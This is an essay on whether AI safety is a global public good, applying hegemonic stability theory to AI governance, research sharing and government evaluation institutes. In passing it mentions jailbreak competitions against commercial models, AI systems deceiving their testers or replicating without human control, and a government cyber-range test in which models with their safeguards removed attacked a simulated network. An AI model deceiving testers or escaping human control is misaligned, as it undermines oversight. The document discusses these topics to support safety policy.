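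Gowa granted that much of what states gain from cooperating looks more like private goods, because states can exclude others from it. But Gowa argued that the theory's simple premises still identify real obstacles. Each government's best policy depends on what the others do, and each knows things about its own conduct that the others cannot see. Both obstacles would affect the three states in the example, since each has to believe that the other two will contribute and be able to check that they have. This is a good reason not to assume that k-groups will form easily, but it does not show that only a hegemon can overcome the obstacles.

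Gowa's largest concession was that the theory neglects the politics of trade between states with no authority above them, where a trading partner may also be a military rival. Webb and Krasner's evidence about allies, published the same year, supports this.

### The size of the leader

Most of these arguments relied on either the theory of public goods or the theory of repeated dealings. Stone and colleagues combined the two in one model. A hegemon chooses a coalition and asks every member for the same level of effort, *a*. A country of size *w* then produces *w·aᵇ* of a public good at a cost of *aᶜ*, where *b* is below 1 and *c* is above 1, so each additional unit of effort yields less and costs more. All countries benefit from the total, *Q*, whether or not they contribute. If a member cheats, the coalition stops producing for *T* periods, then resumes.

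By not paying, a member saves *aᶜ* − *w·aᵇ* once, and then loses *Q* − *aᶜ* in each period of the punishment. It will therefore pay if

*aᶜ* − *w·aᵇ* ≤ (*d* + *d*² + … + *dᵀ*)(*Q* − *aᶜ*).

A smaller country's own effort adds less to the benefits it enjoys, and it saves more by stopping. Small countries are therefore the first to drop out when the hegemon asks for more. The hegemon can get shallow commitments from many countries or deep ones from a few.

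The punishment also has to be believable. Small states can see that a large hegemon would rather keep producing the public good without their contributions than stop. The hegemon therefore has the same weakness as a large ally in NATO, even though the states deal with one another indefinitely.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds, keeping the other countries' combined size at 2 and raising the hegemon's from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with many small states, the effort the hegemon asked for rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the contributors' share of the other countries' total size fell from 44 to 32 per cent. With fewer and more equal states, effort rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the share fell from 62 to 54 per cent.

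A smaller coalition can produce more than a larger one. In one worked example, the hegemon does slightly better by leaving out the smallest of five other states. It can then ask the remaining four for more, and total output rises from 23.79 to 25.12. The excluded state benefits without contributing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every member makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues defend this by noting that most treaties use general rules, but they acknowledge that if the hegemon could set a separate quota for each country, the best arrangement would include every country. NATO's infrastructure programme, with its separately negotiated percentages, looks like such a case. The paper's prediction that larger leaders obtain deeper cooperation was also untested when it was published.

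### Starting cooperation and keeping it going

Stone and colleagues confirm one of the theory's older claims, though for an unexpected reason. In their model, an institution lets states respond to cheating sooner, which makes cooperation broader and deeper. Large hegemons are the ones willing to provide the institution, because free-riding hurts them most. But if they can exclude non-contributors at little loss to themselves, the largest prefer to do that. Stone and colleagues think this fits Britain's bilateral trade deals at the height of its power and American policy in the 1930s. They attribute the more inclusive American policy after 1945 to rivalry with the Soviet Union, which made excluding potential allies too damaging.

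Keohane's argument, this model and the founding of Bretton Woods therefore support the view that dominance can help to start cooperation. The historical evidence for it is thin, because it comes largely from the United States after 1945, when the Soviet threat gave Washington and its allies a separate reason to cooperate. The gold standard spread without a British campaign for it, and if Stein is right about the tariff bargains, even a willing hegemon needs partners who want something it can give.

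The evidence that a hegemon is necessary is weaker. Trade and finance kept opening after the American share of the world economy had fallen, and groups of countries carried out rescues that Kindleberger had assigned to a single country. Webb and Krasner say that the theory's founders never claimed a hegemon was strictly necessary for openness, although Kindleberger came close to claiming it was necessary for stability when he wrote of "one stabilizer". His version is the hardest to dismiss because he was mainly concerned with keeping an open system going through a crisis. The United States still kept its market open and provided emergency finance in the debt crisis of the early 1980s, so the decades after 1970 don't show how the system would cope with a severe shock if its largest member did nothing.

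## In what sense is AI safety a public good?

AI safety is partly a public good. Every country benefits from preventing an AI catastrophe, and it would be hard to exclude any of them. But the methods, staff and institutions that help prevent one often belong to somebody who can withhold them. Kindleberger's hegemon was in a similar position, since it could refuse a country a loan more easily than it could exclude that country from the economic stability its lending produced.

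### The outcome and the means

If an AI system could help a malicious user design a dangerous virus and its developer trains it to refuse, people everywhere become slightly safer. One person's protection does not reduce anyone else's, and the developer cannot limit the protection to its customers. Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is therefore non-rival and non-excludable, which makes it a global public good.

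Blomquist and colleagues separate this kind of core good from the tools that help to provide it, and they draw the same distinction for health. Freedom from pandemics is a public good. A dose of vaccine is one of the tools, and it is a private good. Applying the distinction to AI gives something like this:

| Good | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude others? | Kind of good |
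| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absence of a worldwide AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published safety method | No | No | Public |
| Secret safety method | No | Yes | Club |
| Researchers' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety knowledge to end up public. Intellectual property rules may restrict a method for a while, but Blomquist's team thinks it will eventually influence practice across the field, where researchers have usually published openly. This seems right for ideas that other researchers can easily rediscover, but less certain for methods that only work on the largest systems, since few outsiders can study those. Publication also doesn't help a country that lacks the staff to apply the research.

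A company that keeps a safety method secret still protects everyone when it uses the method on its own systems. But if a competitor without the method builds a system that fails, the damage may spread to countries that had no say in either company's decision. Blomquist and colleagues list among their open research questions the possibility that patents or trade secrets make the benefits of a safety measure excludable, while the harm from its absence is not.

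Much of what people call AI safety concerns harm within a single country. Blomquist and colleagues, for example, use the term to cover bias and privacy violations. If employers in one country use biased hiring software, most of the harm falls on applicants there, and their government can deal with it. Some safety is a private benefit, since customers will pay for a system that doesn't fail them. Markets are likely to supply too little safety when the harm falls on third parties, and national governments are likely to do the same when those third parties live abroad. The case for treating AI safety as a global public good is therefore strongest for preventing catastrophes that cross borders.

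### From friendly AI to a diplomatic phrase

The idea was around well before governments took an interest. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to "friendly AI", meaning safe artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) that its controllers use to benefit humanity.

AI Impacts divided the problem into a technical part and a political part. The technical part was keeping a superintelligent system under control and giving it the right values. AI Impacts treated this as a best-shot good like asteroid defence, which some government would probably make a serious attempt to supply. The political part was getting each government with such a system to refrain from using it to capture the benefits for its own country or its allies. This is harder, because each would be tempted to break the rule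 and would expect its rivals to do the same. Fear of a rival's success could then start a race in which governments neglect the technical work too, so the technical part is easy to supply only if governments have already solved the political one.

The essay assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, which AI Impacts acknowledged was not the case at the time. The essay's definition of the good is also unusually demanding. A superintelligent system that obeyed one government perfectly would be technically safe but could be a disaster for every other country.

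In 2024 the phrase entered diplomacy, mainly through meetings between Chinese and Western experts. In July, Chinese government and academic institutions released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues, who compare it with other statements from that year, describe it as a broad treatment of governance that covers reliability and fairness as well as safety. In the report, the public good is mainly countries' ability to govern AI, which they can improve by learning from one another's policies. Two of the report's listed authors, K. Jia and J. Zhao, appear to be the Kai Jia and Jing Zhao who later co-wrote Blomquist's paper.

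Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used the term in another way at the same conference, during a forum run by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. According to Concordia AI (2024), he argued that independent testers provide a public good that can reduce the industry's safety costs. The companies benefit directly, and other people benefit only if the companies act on the test results.

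The best-known statement that AI safety is a public good came from the third International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Venice in September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, along with governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The participants warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and concluded that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) put the phrase in its headline ten days after the statement.

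Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the recommendations in full. The participants wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and they wanted states to make developers demonstrate that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating themselves without human control. They also proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification, which should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

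Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols themselves as public goods. I doubt this is the best reading. The participants based their argument on how far the risks reach, which concerns the outcome rather than the protocols. They also suggested that countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards, which relies on exclusion. A public outcome may need a club good to support it, because the threat of exclusion gives reluctant states a reason to comply.

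Other documents of that month used the phrase for other things. In the comparison by Blomquist and colleagues, the Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy experts, is mainly about shared scientific understanding of AI. The United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI added institutions, technical infrastructure and help for countries that have little of either. By the 2025 World AI Conference, the claim covered AI as a whole. The conference text, as translated by Geopolitechs, includes the line "AI should serve as a global public good that benefits all of humanity".

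These claims can conflict. A state that gave away powerful AI models would be supplying a public good in the sense of the 2025 text, but doing so might raise the risk of catastrophe. When a government says it is providing AI as a public good, we need to ask which good it means.

### Three layers

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues doubt that AI has a single equivalent of "clean air" that could rally the public, and propose three connected layers instead. The sixteen authors came from institutions in several countries, including Oxford, Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They recommend no particular policy and end with a research agenda.

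The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems and the tools for achieving them, such as open-source tests. Unlike clean air, these are human products that somebody has to maintain. Sharing a test doesn't use it up, but a state may still prefer to keep it private, partly because some safety work also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues hold that this can make particular tools less public without making the underlying safety less public.

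Scientific understanding and the ability to govern AI form the knowledge layer. Both become more valuable as more countries take part, but the expertise to develop and apply them is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

The institutional layer consists of rules, organisations and procedures, such as incident-response protocols. One country can copy another's protocol at no loss to either. But the experienced people who make a protocol work are much scarcer, and an official training one country's regulators cannot train another's on the same day.

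The technical layer includes both the outcome and some of the means of achieving it, and Blomquist and colleagues are unsure whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or a tool for obtaining safety. To judge what a leading state contributes, I find it simpler to ask whether a country would benefit even if it never received the item. A country benefits from the absence of a catastrophe without receiving anything. A test or protocol helps a country only if that country can obtain and use it, or if someone else uses it to prevent a harm that would have reached that country.

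This also limits how far great powers can act as a privileged group, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest they might while keeping their technological lead. A rich state can gain enough from a new safety method to pay for it alone. It may also gain enough from preventing a catastrophe to spend a great deal on it, but prevention depends on how other developers behave, which the state cannot simply buy.

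### Whose job is it?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a public good could weaken accountability. They think it is reasonable to hold the leading AI developers and the states that host them responsible for safety. The natural remedy for free-riding is to ask every country to do more, but most countries build no frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so they have hardly any risk of their own to reduce. If governments describe safety as everyone's task, the few that could do the most may find it easier to wait for the rest.

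Critics objected to climate treaties that imposed uniform duties on countries that had contributed very unequally to the problem. Poorer countries also feared that emissions limits would hold back their growth. In response, the United Nations climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to have similar fears about AI safety requirements.

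The definition of a public good doesn't imply equal duties, because it describes who benefits, not who should pay. For example, clean air is a public good, yet governments make factories fit filters. The Venice participants used the phrase and, in the same document, put the burden of proof on developers. The worry is about how governments will use the phrase, and so far there is little evidence either way.

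AI safety differs from asteroid defence because AI developers create the risk they are reducing. A state that deflects an asteroid does other countries a service, but "contribution" overstates what a developer does when it makes its own system less dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building safety rules at the national and regional level before the global one, partly to avoid diluting responsibility. They point out that nuclear safety developed this way. The Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. However, this path relies on countries learning from accidents, and an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to do so.

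Companies may also invest less in safety advances if they expect to pay for them alone and then have to share them.

### Five developers

How much the overall risk falls depends on which developer reduces its own risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five developers in the world. Four are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The fifth is careless and has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5 per cent.

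| Change | Joint chance per year |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 13.5% |
| One careful developer cuts its risk to zero | 12.7% |
| All four careful developers cut their risk to zero | 10.0% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent | 4.9% |

Cutting the careless developer's risk from 10 to 9 per cent would lower the joint chance of a catastrophe to about 12.6 per cent, a bigger reduction than a careful developer would achieve by making its system perfectly safe. If no developer's risk changed for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe in that period would be about 77 per cent. Perfect safety at one careful developer would lower it only to about 74 per cent, but bringing the careless developer to 1 per cent would lower it to about 40 per cent.

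In Hirshleifer's terms, safety here is close to a summation good, since the separate risks nearly add up, but one developer accounts for most of the total. It becomes a weakest-link good if the risks share a cause. If all five developers rely on the same control technique, and whatever defeats it at a careful developer always defeats it at the careless one too, the chance of at least one failure is 10 per cent, the careless developer's own figure. The careful developers cannot lower it by improving their own systems.

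Now suppose a leading state pays for a new method that halves the risk of any developer that uses it, and publishes it for free. If only the four careful developers adopt it, the joint chance falls from 13.5 to 11.8 per cent. If only the careless one does, it falls to 8.7 per cent, and if all five do, it falls to 6.9 per cent. The leading state pays the same amount in every case, but the method reduces risk only where developers adopt it. Those who most need it may be the least inclined to use it, since careless developers are often in a hurry.

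The leading state might pay them to adopt it. If that state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, cutting the careless developer's risk to 1 per cent is worth about 86 a year to it, roughly ten times what it would gain from perfect safety at one careful developer. Rich countries had a similar reason to support smallpox eradication in poor ones. But health workers in Somalia wanted to stop smallpox, whereas a developer in a rival state might distrust the method, use it badly or refuse to let anyone check. Payment could also reward carelessness, because a developer whose risk was already low would receive nothing.

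The leading state can provide some protections without a careless developer's cooperation. If it finds and fixes flaws in widely used software, an AI system that gets out of control has fewer ways to spread, whoever built it, though other countries still have to install the fixes.

The careless developer in the example, with its 10 per cent chance, could be a company in the leading state itself, since the most capable systems may well be the most dangerous. Helping the other four developers to become perfectly safe would then leave the joint chance at 10 per cent, while the state could reduce it to 4.9 per cent by making its own company as careful as they already are.

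## Can leading AI states supply safety research to everyone?

Published safety research comes closer to the public good in Kindleberger's theory than anything else a leading AI state could offer. Any number of developers can use a published method without leaving less for others, and no one can take it back. A paper costs the same to produce whether ten laboratories read it or ten thousand, whereas a loan draws down the lender's reserves.

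Research is also close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their testers, the others don't have to rediscover it. The leading states are the most likely to make such discoveries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety research needs a great deal of computing power because it involves very large models.

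Finding flaws is different, because it works better when many people take part. In one large competition, entrants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this result in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists, companies and officials draw up at meetings in Singapore.

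### From paper to practice

Developers still have to use what researchers publish. In the example of the five developers, a free method that halved each user's risk did little good unless the careless developer adopted it. In practice too, Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. One example of the adoption problem is watermarking, which adds hidden signals that identify an image or text as AI-generated. Researchers could still make watermarks more reliable, but the largest obstacle is getting companies to agree on a standard and build it into their products.

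Some safety research is of little use to developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse. An open-weight developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and retrain it until it stops refusing. That developer gains little from research on better refusals and needs other work, such as ways to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. A leading state whose companies keep their models closed could therefore pay for excellent research that is of little use to countries relying on open ones.

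### How safety work makes AI more capable

Research that makes AI safer often also makes it more capable, so sharing it may help rivals. This problem is called safety-capability entanglement. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one example. People compare answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the first so that the second scores its answers highly. If people prefer a refusal when somebody asks how to make a poison, the model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that are clear and do what the user asked, so the same training makes the model more useful in general. A rival that learns the method can therefore build a more useful model as well as a safer one.

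A safety method can help a rival even if it doesn't make the rival's AI more capable. Suppose a company has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, but doesn't trust it with customers' bank accounts. A method that makes the agent trustworthy lets the company sell it, and the sales can pay for a more powerful one.

Research on scalable oversight, which uses weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, is harder still to classify. In one version, two strong systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. If this works, developers can catch errors they would otherwise miss, but they can also build systems that no human could reliably check. For this reason the Singapore authors warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that does not make AI safer on balance.

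Other research is much easier to share. A method for proving how much computing power went into training a model would help governments check whether a rival was keeping to an agreed limit, but it wouldn't improve anybody's model. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

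The example of the five developers shows how entanglement affects the leading state's decision. Suppose the careless developer works in a rival state and the four careful ones already use the new method, so their combined chance of causing a catastrophe is 11.8 per cent a year. If the leading state publishes the method and the careless developer adopts it, the chance falls to 6.9 per cent. For a state that would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, this reduction is worth about 49 a year. If the method also makes the rival's systems more capable, the leading state has to weigh that gain against losing part of its lead.

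Publication may be worth less than 49. The method should cut the careless developer's risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but that developer might use it to build a more powerful system with a risk of 8 per cent. The joint risk would then be 9.8 per cent, and publication would be worth only about 20. If the more powerful system brought the developer's risk back to 10 per cent, the leading state would have given up some of its lead without reducing the risk.

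### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, including researchers from Oxford and the Safe AI Forum, looked at four areas in which states already cooperate or experts want them to. These are verification (checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research), and evaluations (tests of what a system can do). For each area, they judged four risks of working with a rival.

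| Area | Pushes AI forward everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage or misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

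Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what every party already knows, although states have sometimes used international standards to favour their own companies. Verification is nearly as safe, but inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall's team suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

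Sharing computers is riskier because a partner can use them to build something harmful. Evaluations are hard to share partly because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons draws on knowledge that governments guard. Testers also look for ways to bring out a model's best performance, and developers can use those methods to improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now include the phrase in their models' standing instructions.

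These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover only risk. Bucknall and colleagues discuss some benefits, such as tests that one country can run and another can trust, but say they did not set out to investigate each area's benefits. So the table doesn't show where cooperation is most worthwhile. Protocols could score well on risk because they give little away, but they might also achieve little. The four areas exclude new training methods such as RLHF, where entanglement is strongest and cooperation would probably look riskier.

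Researchers in rival countries already cooperate without waiting for their governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### What states already share

The most widely backed shared work is the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes existing research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for it, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

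The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. A team of more than 30 wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on the whole report. The writers decided which comments to accept. Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summary they approve line by line. The AI report can appear faster because it doesn't need this approval, but no government has to stand by its findings, and it recommends no policies.

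Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the 2026 panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 29 include China but not the United States, although Bucknall and colleagues name the United States among the countries behind the interim version. Americans still did much of the work. The writers include researchers at Stanford and MIT, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text. Smaller countries also contributed, and the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists four Australian organisations that took part, in addition to the country's panel member. The United Nations is now carrying out a second assessment and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July.

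Reports like these involve little entanglement because they summarise work that is already public. They help most in countries with too few specialists to follow the research themselves, but they can't help with questions that nobody has researched.

The Singapore Consensus is about those questions. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the first meeting, in April 2025, and people from 13 countries attended the second, in May 2026. Contributors to the second edition came from companies in both leading states, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Because harm from AI had grown since the first edition despite efforts at prevention, the second edition has a new section on helping society withstand failures and misuse.

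The two editions of the *Singapore Consensus* define "areas of mutual interest" differently. The 2025 edition (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues) used the phrase for research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition uses it for things developers could collaborate on with minimal downside. The newer definition is easier to satisfy, since sharing can be harmless to a company without being worth the effort. Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information. Both also cite Bucknall and colleagues when listing certain risk evaluations as an area of mutual interest, although Bucknall's team found evaluations harder to cooperate on than verification or protocols.

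### Who pays

The Singapore Consensus says that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the entire output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, and that spending on capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. It doesn't give a figure for what governments and companies spend on safety, and any such figure would be doubtful because safety and capabilities research overlap. A company could defensibly record RLHF as either safety research or product development. Counting publications has the same problem and also misses research that companies don't publish. Participants in the Venice dialogue wanted funding for safety and verification to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development, but they did not name a figure. Until governments agree on what qualifies, a state or company could raise its share by relabelling existing work.

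Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, supplies nine of the fourteen people in the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supplies the other five. Anyone may reuse the report's text under an open licence. Singapore's government organised the two meetings held in Singapore. So Britain and Singapore, which are not leading AI states, arrange the editing and the meetings, while much of the research comes from the leading states, where companies pay for part of it and decide how much to publish.

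Some proposals would have states fund the research through a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The laboratory would have its own engineers and computing power, and companies would give it access to their models. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a smaller version, a shared computing cluster, and mention ITER, an international fusion power project that is nine years behind schedule, as a discouraging precedent.

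Access to the models would probably be the hardest thing to negotiate. Researchers can run many tests by sending questions to a model from outside, but they need its parameters to study its inner workings, and anyone who has the parameters can copy the model. A joint laboratory might also draw scarce researchers away from the companies whose systems most need them.

A group funding safety research would not need every state as a member. A few rich allies could form a k-group, meaning a group whose members benefit from providing a good even if no one else contributes. They could agree each member's share of the cost in advance, as NATO did for its pipelines, and publish the results. Non-members would free-ride, but their use of the research would cost the members nothing extra, and the members would be safer if careless developers used it.

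### What self-interest leaves out

Entanglement gives companies more reason to fund safety research that is hard to share than research that is easy to share. Customers hesitate to use AI agents because they doubt that the agents are reliable and secure, so a company that solves this problem will sell more, but it has much less reason to publish the solution. A company would lose little by publishing a method for verifying that a foreign government is keeping a promise, but it has few customers for that kind of proof.

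A leading state could fund the second kind, and has a selfish reason to, because it would be one of the main users of a method for checking on its rivals. Like the largest member of a privileged group, it would still fund too little, because it would not count the harm a catastrophe would do to other countries. It is also likely to choose research that suits its own circumstances, and may neglect how systems behave in languages that few of its citizens speak.

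Self-interest would probably produce a good deal of safety research, but too little of it would be published. A leading state could partly fix this at little expense by requiring grant recipients to publish their results, at least for work such as verification that gives rivals little advantage. It would need regulation to make companies publish research they fund themselves, and companies may respond by doing less of it.

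## Can leading AI states supply evaluation capacity to everyone?

Safety research can show developers how to make AI systems safer, but a government also needs evaluation capacity to find out how dangerous a particular system is. That capacity consists of tests, access to the model, the means to run it and the expertise to judge what it does. A leading state can give some of these away at almost no cost, but it can hardly share others.

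| Part | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude others? | Kind of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open test software and published methods | No | No | Public |
| Unpublished test results | No | Yes | Club |
| Access to an unreleased model | Hardly | Yes | Club |
| Expert staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

Test questions don't fit neatly into the table. Any number of countries can use the same questions, but a published test gradually becomes less useful. Models may pick up widely shared questions in training and then score well without being more capable. The American company Scale AI worked with the US government's testing centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's head of policy says that governments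 need tests the models have never seen.

### One test from access to report

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes enough about its work for readers to follow one test from start to finish. In late 2026 it tested how well OpenAI's models could attack a company's computer network on their own.

The institute first needed access to the models, which it has no legal power to demand, so it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). OpenAI says the testers had a pre-release version of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. They ran it without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks. Ordinary customers get the model with those safeguards on, so a government that had only bought access could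 not have repeated the test.

The institute also built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for the models to attack. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Designing, building and securing the network took five months, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026).

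Running the test was cheap compared with the skilled work beforehand, which must have accounted for most of the expense. The testers gave each model a network connection and one objective, to take control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

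The institute published its findings on 1 December with many caveats. Nobody was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than intended. The network was also small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' results. The Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier and to disconnect systems that don't need the internet.

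A hospital in any country can follow that advice, so the published report is a public good. But GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks by then. The British prime minister saw the findings before governments that relied on the public report did. Governments that relied on the news may also have been misled, because RFJ and TRT Haber both gave the model's time as a little over five hours, about a third of the median.

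### States without an institute

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 40 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave), system-level evaluation and safety audits. The assessment would miss any testing that a government keeps secret, and 24 countries are too few to represent the world.

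Software is the easiest gap for a leading state to fill. The British institute gives away Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. A tester supplies the tasks, a way of putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the results, and Inspect runs the test and records what happens. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent testers, including some in the United States. Inspect saves a new institute from writing its own software, but the institute still needs good tasks and people who can interpret the results.

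Open-weight models also make access easier, since testers don't have to ask the developer. But the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state that could only test open-weight models would therefore learn about a dangerous ability months after it first appeared in a closed one.

States depend on developers, and on developers' governments, for access to the newest closed models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude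 Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations had it. The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The United States dropped the request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about permanence. Later that month the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can buy staff and computing power but can't guarantee access. If the United States could interrupt access for a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, other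 countries have less reason to count on access.

### The American centre

The United States set up its own institute in February 2024, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding and that the American institute planned to work with the British one when advising the two companies.

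The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a move away from "safety". In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. An Associated Press investigation, published in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing some of its safety reports. Congress began asking why in August. Two anonymous former officials said a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress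 findings, though others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

The White House has also kept its testing rules secret. It finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August 2026, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not released the document or the measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The United States would lose little by sharing the general method while keeping the test questions hidden.

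NIST lets developers use a test without seeing it. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service in which developers submit a model, NIST runs it on hidden data, and the developers receive scores they can compare with those of other models. Organisations and individuals can take part if they accept the rules, which makes the service a club good with easy admission. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme so far tests performance more than danger.

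### American tests of Chinese models

In May 2026 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones and that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had said the model roughly matched two recent American models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The centre found the model closer to the older GPT-5, though nearly level with the best American models in mathematics.

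The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the trend. An index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap, and The Decoder suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda.

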